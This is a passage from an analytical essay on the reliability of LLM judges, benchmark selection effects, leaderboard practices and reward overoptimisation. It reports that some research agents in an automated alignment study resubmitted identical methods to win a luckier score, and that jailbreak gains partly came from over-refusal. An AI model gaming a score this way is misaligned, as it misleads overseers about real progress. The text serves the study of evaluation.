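The unexplained part is not necessarily noise, although the paper's title suggests it is. The template includes an instruction to think about how much each criterion should count "for this particular task and knowledge domain". A judge that follows this instruction will use different weights for a coding question and a letter of condolence, but the regression has a single set of weights for all prompts. Suppose a judge scores entirely by correctness on half the prompts and entirely by style on the other half. If the marks for correctness and style vary independently and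 by the same amount, R² is only 0.5, even though nothing about the judge is random.

Changing weights can't explain everything, however, because they matter less when the marks resemble each other. If the marks for correctness and style correlate at 0.8, which is roughly what the factor analysis of GPT-4o implies, the same judge would have an R² of 0.9. Changing weights could account for some of GPT-4o-mini's 26%, but hardly for DeepSeek's 90%, unless DeepSeek's marks are only weakly correlated on single answers. Feuer and colleagues define a version of the measure with separate weights for each cluster of questions, but their headline figures come from the pooled regression.

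DeepSeek also had trouble with the format, and the software records a tie when it can't find a verdict in the judge's output. This happened for about 13% of DeepSeek's marks in one group of models and 17% in another, compared with 0.06% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to give a usable safety mark a third of the time. These failures alone couldn't produce 90% unexplained variance, but they suggest that DeepSeek-R1-32B was a poor choice for this template. All four judges are small or old by current standards, and none is Arena-Hard-Auto's default judge.

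A hidden preference could also produce unexplained variance. If a judge consistently favours confident answers and none of the five marks reflects this, the preference is treated as error in the regression. Such a bias would be worse than noise for anyone who trains on the scores. Having the judge compare the same answers several times would help to separate bias from noise.

The study's other main finding is that the judges' scores barely distinguish between the criteria. The correlations above 0.93 mentioned earlier are averages over all four judges. They seem to compare how each criterion orders the models, and the first group contained eleven models besides the baseline, from OPT-125m to a version of GPT-4. A careful human examiner might well produce high correlations with such an uneven group, because OPT-125m is bad at nearly everything. The loadings in the factor analyses are better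 evidence, and they were also similar for all four judges. The researchers also had judges score some criteria one at a time. The scores changed a great deal but the order of the models barely did, so asking for all the scores at once is not the only cause of the overlap between criteria.

Chehbouni and colleagues cite similar results from other tasks. Hu and colleagues found that LLM judges confused criteria such as fluency and relevance, and often applied their own definition of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt. Researchers can also be careless about definitions. Chehbouni and colleagues examined three papers that used LLM judges to rate the fluency of summaries on the same benchmark. Only one gave the judge the benchmark's own definition, and it added a confusing remark about "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. Neither study of Arena-Hard-Auto had people score the same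 answers on the five criteria, so it is unclear how much better people would distinguish between them.

### From verdicts to a ranking

When Feuer and colleagues ran their regression on Arena-Hard-Auto's final Bradley-Terry scores, with GPT-4o-mini as judge, R² rose from 0.703 to 0.998. They conclude that Bradley-Terry scoring hides the uncertainty in the verdicts and makes the ranking look more reliable than it is.

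Averaging alone could produce most of this jump. Suppose differences between models account for 10% of the variance in single verdicts, and the other 90% varies independently from prompt to prompt. Averaging over 500 prompts reduces the prompt-to-prompt variance to 0.90 / 500 = 0.0018 and leaves the variance between models at 0.10. Differences between models then account for 0.10 / 0.1018, or 98%, of the variance in the averages. If the criterion scores follow those differences, R² will be close to 1 even without Bradley-Terry.

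The regression probably has one data point per model, so it would be fitting five criteria to eleven points. With so few points, five columns of random numbers would reach an R² of about 0.5 on average. Adding squares and products gives the regression 20 terms, more than enough to fit eleven points perfectly, and the paper reports an R² of 1.000 for that version. These R² values are therefore little help in judging whether the ranking is trustworthy.

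The paper's objection about transitivity is stronger. Preferences are transitive if a judge that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Bradley-Terry assumes this because it gives each model one strength. Yet a judge can break the rule without being random. Suppose it prefers whichever answer wins on more criteria, and three answers rank as follows:

- on correctness, A is best, then B, then C
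- on completeness, B is best, then C, then A
- on style, C is best, then A, then B

A beats B on correctness and style, B beats C on correctness and completeness, and C beats A on completeness and style. So the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

Suppose three models show the same pattern in a milder form. Over many prompts, the judge prefers A to B 60% of the time, B to C 60% of the time and C to A 60% of the time. Arena-Hard-Auto never makes these comparisons, because it compares each model only with the baseline. If A beats baseline G 60% of the time, B 55% and C 50%, the published ranking is A, B, C.

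From these scores, Bradley-Terry also predicts how A would do against C. A's odds against the baseline are 60/40 = 1.5 and C's are 50/50 = 1, so A should beat C in 1.5 / (1.5 + 1) = 60% of comparisons. In fact the judge prefers C 60% of the time. More prompts would only narrow the confidence intervals around a prediction that is wrong. The order also depends on the baseline:

| Baseline | A | B | C | Ranking |
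|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 60% | 55% | 50% | A, B, C |
| A | 50% | 40% | 60% | C, A, B |
| B | 60% | 50% | 40% | A, B, C |
| C | 40% | 60% | 50% | B, C, A |

Each model comes first under at least one baseline. The numbers are invented, and comparisons with a single baseline can't show how often real verdicts on Arena-Hard-Auto form such cycles. But there is some evidence that the baseline matters. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer and colleagues changed one part of the benchmark at a time, with GPT-4o-mini as judge, and found that the scores were most sensitive to the choice of baseline. The judge's instructions also mattered a good deal. Letting the judge write its own answer first and showing it each pair in both orders made little difference, though both add to the cost.

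Replacing the technical prompts with questions from forums such as AskHistorians hardly changed the models' ranking either. The researchers take this as a sign that the scores depend little on subject knowledge. It may also mean that the better models were better at both kinds of question.

Some of the other criticisms in *When Judgment Becomes Noise* apply to Elo ratings but not to Arena-Hard-Auto's scores, which the paper also calls "ELO". Elo ratings, which come from chess, change after every game, so they depend on the order of the games. Arena-Hard-Auto fits its scores to all the verdicts at once, so the order has no effect.

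### Separating the judge from the answers it marks

Feuer and colleagues also combine several statistics from psychology into an index of validity, and infer from it that repeated runs of the benchmark could give noticeably different results. One of these statistics is Cronbach's alpha, which psychologists use to check whether the items of a test belong together. It is high when different questions rank the models consistently.

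*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows why a reliability coefficient may provide little information about the judge. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten points, so that the correct verdict on every point was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged them and gave usable verdicts for 180, with errors on 4.72% of the points. KR-20, the counterpart of Cronbach's alpha for yes-or-no items, was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts, which is poor by common standards. A perfect judge would have scored almost the same, because KR-20 for the correct verdicts was 0.523.

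KR-20 depends heavily on how much the answers differ in quality. In simulations with the same 4.72% error rate, Zhu raised it from 0.01 to 0.68 just by making the answers more varied. A low value may therefore mean that the judge is erratic or that the answers are similar in quality. Errors can also raise KR-20 if a judge that scores one point of an answer too high tends to score the others too high. The experiment had one judge and only 13 usable questions, but the argument follows from the formula.

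Zhu comments on *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, which compares four judges on one benchmark. The answers therefore can't explain the differences between the judges, but a higher alpha still doesn't mean that a judge is more accurate. A similar caution probably applies to schematic adherence. R² also depends on how much the answers differ, so the 26% unexplained variance for one group of models might be higher or lower for another, even with the same judge.

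To study the judge itself, researchers must either compare its verdicts with correct ones or vary the judge and its instructions while keeping the answers fixed. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) did both with ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In one task, judges were given the correct answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, and decided whether each of 600 responses was right. Across 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort, average accuracy was 96.5%, and the worst combination reached 92.7%.

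This result may make the judges look slightly better than they are. On 553 of the 600 items, at least 90% of the combinations agreed and the judges' own answer became the label, so an error that nearly all of them shared would count as correct. Still, recent judges can clearly compare an answer with a key. Feuer and colleagues found weaknesses on open questions without a key, and these may partly reflect the judges of 2024.

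Judges with similar accuracy made different kinds of errors. Accepted wrong answers made up 81.3% of errors with a minimal prompt and 52.4% with long, detailed instructions. On items where nearly all combinations agreed, GPT-5.5 erred only by rejecting right answers and Gemini 3.7 Flash only by accepting wrong ones. The answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Gemini 3.7 Flash may have been lenient towards a related model. Similarly, Zhu found that Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 10.4% of the points missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those present. Accuracy alone doesn't show which kind of error a judge tends to make, yet a judge that errs by accepting wrong answers is much easier to exploit in training than one that errs by rejecting right ones.

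Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared low with medium reasoning effort in newer models and found no change in accuracy or leniency. This seems to conflict with the table of unexplained variance, where both open models did worse with no reasoning, but the table measures whether verdicts followed from a set of marks rather than whether they were right.

In another task, the same ten models rated sentences for sentiment and toxicity. Their average ratings differed from those of human raters by only 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 7. But changing only the rating scale could shift a judge's average by up to 0.93 points, mostly when the scale ran from −3 to 3 and the judge was rating toxicity. No model was the best judge throughout. For toxicity, GLM-5.3 came first under four of the twelve designs and ninth under two others.

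These tasks are simpler than an Arena-Hard-Auto comparison because each concerns one quality, and one of them comes with the correct answer. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that design choices mattered more as the task became more subjective. On the 47 answers whose correctness was hard to determine even with the answer key, two judges that differed only in the underlying model disagreed 36.5% of the time.

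## Choosing methods and checkpoints by their score

When researchers tune a training recipe by its benchmark score, the number of candidates grows quickly. Five learning rates, four data mixtures and five checkpoints per run give 100 candidates, and the paper may describe only one of them.

Choosing by benchmark score is sometimes harmless. For example, nearly any judge will give a bad score to a model that writes gibberish because its learning rate was too high. The score's errors matter more when the remaining candidates are close in quality, or when the benchmark favours one kind of candidate. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, fine-tuned a model several times with the same training budget and varied only how much of the data came from Chatbot Arena. The model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% with no Chatbot Arena data to 49.9% with 70%, but other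 tasks benefited little. Arena-Hard takes its prompts from Chatbot Arena, so a team that picked its data mixture by this score would choose the 70% version and could easily mistake it for better data in general.

### The best of many equal candidates

Even an unbiased score misleads when researchers keep the highest of many. Take *n* candidates that all have the same true quality μ, and let each score contain independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The chance that a single score lies below μ + *x*σ is Φ(*x*), the cumulative normal distribution. The chance that all *n* lie below it is Φ(*x*)ⁿ. For 100 candidates, this chance is 50% when Φ(*x*) = 0.5^(1/100) = 0.9931, which gives *x* = 2.46. In half of all such searches, then, the winning score is more than 2.46σ too high. The average is slightly higher, because the best score can overshoot by a lot but rarely falls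 far short:

expected best score = μ + *m*(*n*) × σ

| Candidates *n* | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *m*(*n*) | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.25 | 2.51 | 2.65 |

This upward bias is the selection effect. Much of it comes from the first few candidates, so even a small search can mislead a team. If σ is one point, which is within the range Lambert cites for reasoning models, the best of five identical models will appear 1.2 points better than it is, and the best of 100 will appear 2.5 points better. Checkpoints from the same run resemble each other and share some of their random error, so choosing among 100 of them produces less bias than choosing among 100 independent candidates.

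Real candidates also differ in quality. If their true qualities are normally distributed around μ with standard deviation τ, the best estimate of the winner's true quality is

expected quality of the winner = μ + *k* × (winning score − μ)

*k* = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The factor *k* is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences. Multiplying the winner's lead over the average by *k* estimates how much better it really is. Suppose a team tries 20 settings with σ = 1 and τ = 0.5. The scores then have a standard deviation of √1.25 = 1.12, and the winner should score about 1.87 × 1.12 = 2.1 points above the average. But *k* is only 0.2, so the winner is really about 0.4 points better. If the settings differ more, with τ = 2, the winner scores about 4.2 points above the average, and about 3.3 of those are real. Picking the top score is still the best policy in both cases, but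 reporting the winner's measured lead as the size of the improvement overstates it.

This calculation can also include bias. If the judge overrates some candidates for traits unrelated to quality, such as longer answers, the winner's expected lead splits among quality, bias and noise in proportion to their variances. When the variances are equal, each accounts for a third of the lead. Scoring the winner again on new prompts with the same judge removes only the third that comes from noise.

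### A hundred loss functions scored on MT-Bench

*Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (Lu, Chan and colleagues, 2024) gives an unusually clear example of this kind of search, because a program ran it and the researchers published the leading candidates. They used GPT-4 to write new loss functions for preference optimisation. They first gave it several known losses, written as code, with the score each had achieved, and GPT-4 proposed a new one. If the code failed to run in a short test, GPT-4 got the error message and tried again. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the new loss, scored it on MT-Bench, added the result to GPT-4's prompt and asked for another proposal.

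In a small trial of the same loop on image classification, the score was accuracy against known labels. The three best losses also worked on other networks and in longer training. Chatbot responses had no such labels, so GPT-4, which generated the losses, also judged the models trained with them.

All these losses depend on how far training has shifted the policy towards the better answer in a pair:

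ρ = log(π(better) / π₀(better)) − log(π(worse) / π₀(worse))

Here π is the probability that the policy gives an answer, and π₀ is that probability before preference training. DPO's loss is log(1 + e^(−βρ)), where β controls how strongly the loss reacts to ρ. The loss gets smaller as the policy favours the better answer more. Most of the leading discoveries combine this loss with another known one.

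After trying about 100 losses, Lu and colleagues selected seven with high MT-Bench scores and tested them on tasks not used in the search. The table also includes two models trained with DPO, one they trained themselves and the official release of the model whose recipe they followed. The last column gives the win rate against human-preferred summaries of Reddit posts.

| Loss | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Summaries |
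|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBAQL | 7.978 | 11.4% | 10.7% | 84.7% |
| AQL | 7.953 | 13.6% | 11.1% | 81.9% |
| PADLL | 7.941 | 14.9% | 14.1% | 88.5% |
| AQFL | 7.931 | 15.6% | 13.6% | 85.0% |
| CELL | 7.925 | 12.3% | 10.3% | 86.3% |
| LRML (DiscoPOP) | 7.916 | 14.8% | 13.2% | 87.6% |
| PFL | 7.900 | 10.7% | 8.2% | 79.8% |
| DPO, trained by the researchers | 7.888 | 12.8% | 11.2% | 88.3% |
| DPO, official model | 7.810 | 14.7% | 12.0% | not listed |

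All seven discovered losses beat both DPO models on MT-Bench, and the top one, DBAQL, leads the better DPO model by 0.090. But the two DPO models differ by 0.078 even though they use the same loss, and the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring discovered losses is also 0.078.

The gap of 0.078 between the two DPO models allows a crude estimate of σ, the standard deviation of the noise. Two equally good models differ by 1.13σ on average, which suggests that σ is about 0.07, though with only one pair to go on it could easily be half or twice that. If σ is 0.07 and 20 losses were all exactly as good as DPO, whose two scores average 7.849, the best of them would score about 7.98. DBAQL scored the same, and the search that found it tried 100 losses. Many of those were probably worse than DPO, so fewer than 100 had a realistic chance of scoring highest. DBAQL may still be a better loss than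 DPO, but its MT-Bench score is very little evidence of that.

On AlpacaEval 2, by contrast, DBAQL scored lower than DPO, with a length-controlled win rate of 11.4% against 12.8%. The standard errors are around 0.6 points, so that difference could be chance. The gap is clearer in the models' win rates against their starting model, where DBAQL reached 54.4% and DPO 63.3%, with standard errors under half a point. Three other discoveries, AQFL, PADLL and LRML, scored higher than the researchers' DPO model on AlpacaEval 2, with and without length control.

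Ranking the seven discoveries on both benchmarks shows how little the two orders have in common. Spearman's rank correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

DBAQL ranks first on MT-Bench and sixth on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, which adds 25 to the sum of squared rank differences. The sum for all seven is 48, so the Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 1 − 288/336 = 0.14.

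This figure is weak evidence about the benchmarks in general. With seven points, a correlation needs to reach about 0.79 to differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level. Leaving out DBAQL raises the correlation to 0.49, and leaving out PFL lowers it to −0.37. The seven losses were also selected from the top of about 100 on MT-Bench, so their MT-Bench scores span less than a tenth of a point, and much of the difference between them may be luck. The two benchmarks might agree quite well across all 100 or so losses, including the bad ones.

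The summarisation results fit this explanation. Across the seven losses, summarisation win rates have a rank correlation of 0.64 with length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 but exactly zero with MT-Bench. Neither held-out test was used for selection, so the losses could still differ on them by more than noise. This comparison also has only seven data points.

### What the held-out tests caught

The researchers deserve credit for running and publishing these further tests, without which DBAQL would have been the obvious winner. They instead chose LRML, which they named DiscoPOP, because it did consistently well elsewhere and has an unusual shape, although it was only sixth on MT-Bench. The held-out tests therefore became part of a second, much smaller selection. Two of them also use GPT-4 models as judges, so a preference that these judges share with the MT-Bench judge could raise a method's score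 on both tests as well as on MT-Bench.

The size of DiscoPOP's improvement depends on which DPO model it is compared with. In their introduction, Lu and colleagues report that the raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 11.23% with their own DPO model to 13.21% with DiscoPOP. Against the official DPO model, the gain is 1.2 points, or 0.05 points with length control. On summaries, DiscoPOP and DPO were about equal.

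The third held-out task was to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier, not an LLM judge, scored the reviews. DiscoPOP did slightly better than DPO over part of the range of β, but its training failed when β was 0.01 or lower, or 2.5 or higher. The researchers think this is probably because the search had used only β = 0.05.

DiscoPOP's formula makes the failure at low β easier to understand:

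loss = (1 − *w*) × log(1 + e^(−βρ)) + *w* × e^(−βρ)

*w* = logistic(βρ / 0.05)

At the start of training, ρ is 0 and *w* is one half. As the policy begins to favour the better answer, *w* rises and moves weight to the second term, which is larger there. The loss therefore rises from 0.85 to a peak of 0.88 at βρ = 0.07 before it falls. It also dips to about 0.79 where the policy slightly favours the worse answer. With β = 0.05, the policy passes the peak at ρ = 1.4, but with β = 0.01 the peak is at ρ = 7, which is much harder to reach. Lu and colleagues suspect that training got stuck in the dip when the model wrote mostly negative reviews. A search that scores every loss at a single setting cannot rule out a loss that is so sensitive to the setting.

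### Unequal numbers of tries

The selection effect also distorts comparisons between a new method and a baseline. If both are equally good but researchers keep the best of *a* settings for the new method and the best of *b* for the baseline, the expected gap between them is

(*m*(*a*) − *m*(*b*)) × σ

Trying ten settings for the new method and one for the baseline gives the new method a 1.5σ advantage from luck alone. If the baseline gets five settings, the advantage is still 0.4σ. Tuning also brings real gains, which a baseline run with default settings misses.

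The DiscoPOP search favored DPO in one way and the discovered losses in another. Every loss used the same hyperparameters, from a recipe built around DPO, which probably helped DPO. But GPT-4 had about 100 attempts to find a loss that worked well with those hyperparameters, while DPO was one fixed formula. It is hard to say which advantage was bigger. In most comparisons, readers can't tell which method had the advantage without knowing how many settings each one got, and re-running the baseline helps only if it gets a similar number of tries.

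### Private variants on a public leaderboard

The same inequality can arise between companies. Chatbot Arena lets developers test unreleased models under anonymous names and see their scores, but only released models appear on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues collected battles from the site in early 2025 and identified 27 private variants from Meta in March alone, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. They counted ten from Google between January and March and none from academic laboratories. Selecting the variant with the highest score has the same statistical effect whether the scores come from human voters or an LLM judge.

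A developer near the end of a project often has several versions of similar overall quality but with different strengths. According to Singh and colleagues, the developer may then choose the version with a clear lead on a leaderboard like this one. Several of these researchers work at Cohere, a developer whose models are ranked there, so they know the situation but aren't neutral about it.

To estimate the advantage, they simulated variants with a range of true strengths and recorded the highest score. They report two different results, about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 from twenty in another. They also ran a test on the real site, where two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

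Arena, which runs the site, replied that the simulated gain depends on a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Its own analysis found that selection adds only about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes. A rough calculation supports this. On Arena's scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so 3,000 votes per variant against equally strong opponents give a standard error of about 6 points. The best of 50 equal variants would then score about 14 points too high, or slightly less once ties are counted. With 27 variants and only 1,000 votes each, the excess would be about 22 points.

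The reply is also right that the 17-point difference between the identical copies is unremarkable, since their 95% intervals extend about 20 points either way. But the difference still separates them by four places in the ranking, and a developer who can submit twice and publish once can choose the luckier result.

Much of the disagreement is about variants that really differ. Arena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, and this seems correct for a developer choosing among its own variants. But someone using the leaderboard to compare two companies may be comparing the best of one company's 27 attempts with the other's only attempt. In a second simulation by Singh and colleagues, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one in this way. The leaderboard is then accurate about the two released models but misleading about which company generally builds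 better ones.

New votes reduce the part of the advantage that comes from luck. Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived after release. If the old votes stay in the total, 2,000 new ones would reduce an 11-point bias to about 7 points. New votes can't remove an advantage that comes from pleasing Arena's voters in particular, because the new voters have much the same tastes. Arena's operators don't regard such an advantage as a fault. The Decoder quotes them as calling it "a positive thing" if private testing helps models match millions of people's preferences.

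Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still allows every developer to test multiple variants before release, within the system's capacity. Scores from private testing stay "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. Singh and colleagues had asked for a fixed limit, such as three variants at a time, and for every score to be published, but the policy includes neither.

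### Agents that search by score

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic had AI agents do the whole search. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that fine-tunes models to lower their measured rates of safety failures such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The largest experiment of this kind so far seems to be in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Its agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had ten faults to correct in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

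Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier results, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one processor and received a score. It never saw the test questions. The score combined three to five measures, some with fixed rules and others with an LLM judge. For each measure, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

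gap closed = (score − untrained score) / (1 − untrained score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these values. Unlike an ordinary average, it is zero if any single measure fails to improve, so a method can't score well by improving only one. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly damaged general ability on three ground-truth benchmarks.

The best methods closed between 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96%, for reward hacking. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that the best of roughly 150 noisy scores is biased upwards. The bias is probably small for most of the faults. A measure with 200 test questions and a score near 50% has a standard error of 3.5 points, or 7% of the remaining gap, and combining four such measures reduces this to about 3.5%. If all 150 methods were equally good, luck would add about 9 percentage points to the best result. If their true results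 had a standard deviation of 20 points, luck would add less than 2. Luck can't explain the 82% for deception, but it could matter for sycophancy, where repeated searches under the same conditions gave noticeably different results.

The researchers held out one benchmark per fault, and the top method beat the untrained model on it for all ten faults. Some of these tests were more demanding than others. For prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it processes, the held-out test used a different dataset and gave the model tools. For power seeking, it used unseen games from a benchmark that the agents were already optimising. The researchers then used the held-out scores to choose among the leading methods, so they needed another independent test and used Petri. In Petri, an auditor model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test, and a judge rates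 the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every fault and conversation length, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, so these results still depend on one model's verdicts.

For two faults, the researchers also ran Petri on methods from further down the ranking. Lower ratings are safer.

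| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Moving from the bottom to the middle of the ranking made the models much safer, but moving from the middle to the top made almost no difference. The researchers suggest that the agents may have learned all they could from these benchmarks, that such small models may have been close to the safest behaviour they could learn, or that returns may diminish steadily. They point out that four methods per fault are too few to tell these explanations apart.

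Using several measures seems to have been important. When the agents had only one jailbreak benchmark to improve, they raised their score on it substantially, but the average change on three others was close to zero. Much of the apparent progress came from models that refused more. On the StrongREJECT benchmark, methods that failed a separate check for excessive refusals closed 95% of the gap, compared with 43% for those that passed. A similar test on prompt injection had mixed results. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on its own benchmark and 69%, 2% and −12% on three others.

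The checks on general ability missed some damage. IFEval, a benchmark of whether models follow precise instructions, fell for all ten chosen methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Each fall was within its margin of error, and the evaluator reacted only to losses of more than about 11 to 13 points. Ten falls out of ten are unlikely to be chance, even though some of the models and all of the test questions overlap. The agents were selecting for safety scores, and losses below the evaluator's limit carried no penalty.

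Some agents tried to exploit the selection effect by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. The researchers flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, and 26 of those were such resubmissions. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". A lucky re-run reached the top three of its ranking, but the researchers excluded it from the reported results.

The comparison with human researchers also involves unequal numbers of tries. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas, and none could revise an idea after seeing its score. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea for each fault, but by then they had tested many methods. Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. Anthropic is less careful in its summary, where it reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the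 deception gap and human researchers 20%. These figures seem to match a chart in the paper that compares the average of the agents' best methods with the average human idea. If so, a good part of the difference comes from comparing the agents' best methods with typical human ideas.

In a final experiment, Petri itself supplied the score that guided the search. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After more than 50 attempts, its best version closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The 65% is the top result on the same audit that guided the search, so it probably overstates somewhat how well the agent's method works. To block some easy ways of raising the score, the researchers rejected versions that refused more harmless requests or more often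 recognised that they were being tested. In similar searches on two open models, they also checked for incoherent text, which the judge would otherwise have rated as harmless.

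## Using an LLM judge as the reward

In reinforcement learning, a judge's errors can shape the policy. Liu and colleagues compared judges that reason before scoring with judges that don't, and described their training runs in enough detail to follow one training step.

### One step of training

1. The policy writes eight answers to a prompt. It draws each word at random from its own probabilities, so the answers differ.
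2. The judge marks each answer from 0 to 9. Whole marks would produce many ties, so the reward is an average of the possible marks, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. If the judge gives 60% to a mark of 7 and 40% to an 8, the reward is 7.4.
3. The algorithm turns the rewards into advantages, using the group's mean and standard deviation.
4. The algorithm updates the policy according to these advantages. A cap on the change stops a single batch from moving the policy very far.
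5. The updated policy answers new prompts, and the cycle starts again.

If four answers in a group have rewards of 6.0, 6.4, 5.6 and 8.0, the mean is 6.5 and the standard deviation is 0.91, so the advantages are −0.55, −0.11, −0.99 and +1.65. If the gaps were a tenth as large, with rewards of 6.45, 6.49, 6.41 and 6.65, the advantages would be the same. So when a policy's answers are all about equally good, a judge's slight preference for certain wording can change the policy as much as a real difference in quality would.

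Many teams add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. They measure drift with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the policy's own answers, of

log(π(answer) / π₀(answer))

where π and π₀ are again the probabilities under the current policy and the starting model. The divergence is zero at the start. If the policy has become ten times as likely to give its typical answers, it is log 10, or about 2.3. The algorithm then maximises the average reward minus some multiple of this number.

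A judge can also compare answers in pairs, and an answer's reward is then the share of the other seven answers in its group that it beats. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size, and Liu and colleagues found that training took about six times as long. Even when the judge marked each answer separately, a run of 1,200 steps took around 120 hours, with four machines training the policy and another four running the judge.

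### The overoptimisation curves

Researchers had often seen a policy's reward rise while its answers got worse, but measuring this properly would have taken a huge number of human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, a language model that outputs a score instead of text. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on most of these labels. They then optimised answers against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

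They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the policy writes *n* answers and the proxy picks one, so the policy itself never changes. The other way was reinforcement learning. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores followed two curves:

best-of-*n*: gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The coefficient α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors lower it later. For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The table calculates this curve with invented coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.25, and assumes that the proxy score rises by 1.2 for each unit of *d*. In the experiments, the proxy scores were only roughly linear.

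| Answers *n* | KL divergence | *d* | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.83 | 1.35 | 1.63 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.40 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 0.66 |

The gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) = 2. When the proxy is used to pick the best of 60,000 answers, the gold score is hardly higher than when it is used to pick the best of four, although the proxy score is four times as high. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1). It can't be right very close to zero, where its slope is infinite, but the other formulas the researchers tried fitted worse. The best-of-*n* formula passed a stricter test, since they chose it using data up to *n* = 1,000 and it then predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

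Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in gold score mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Independent, normally distributed errors in the proxy's scores couldn't cause the decline on their own. Part of each gain in proxy score would be luck, as in the selection of checkpoints, but the gold score would still rise.

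One of their examples is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers, the proxy picked "A sponge". Out of 100, it picked a muddled sentence about tornadoes, which it scored at 0.90, against 0.23 for the sponge. The gold model scored the tornado answer at −0.34 and the sponge at 0.48. But out of 30,000, the proxy picked a definition of a pothole, which the gold model also scored above the sponge, at 0.55. The gold model is itself a stand-in for people, and this design can't detect its mistakes.

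The gold score declined less with larger proxy reward models. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It did not improve the score at any given KL divergence from the starting model, though Gao and colleagues suspected that this result depended on their settings. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further in KL divergence than best-of-*n* did for the same improvement, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other.

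Preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model, seems to behave similarly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fits its results when GPT-4's win rates replace the gold score. Correcting for answer length during training did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

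A proxy trained on more comparisons can withstand more optimisation, but the benefit grows very slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a limit on the gain in true quality from *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)))

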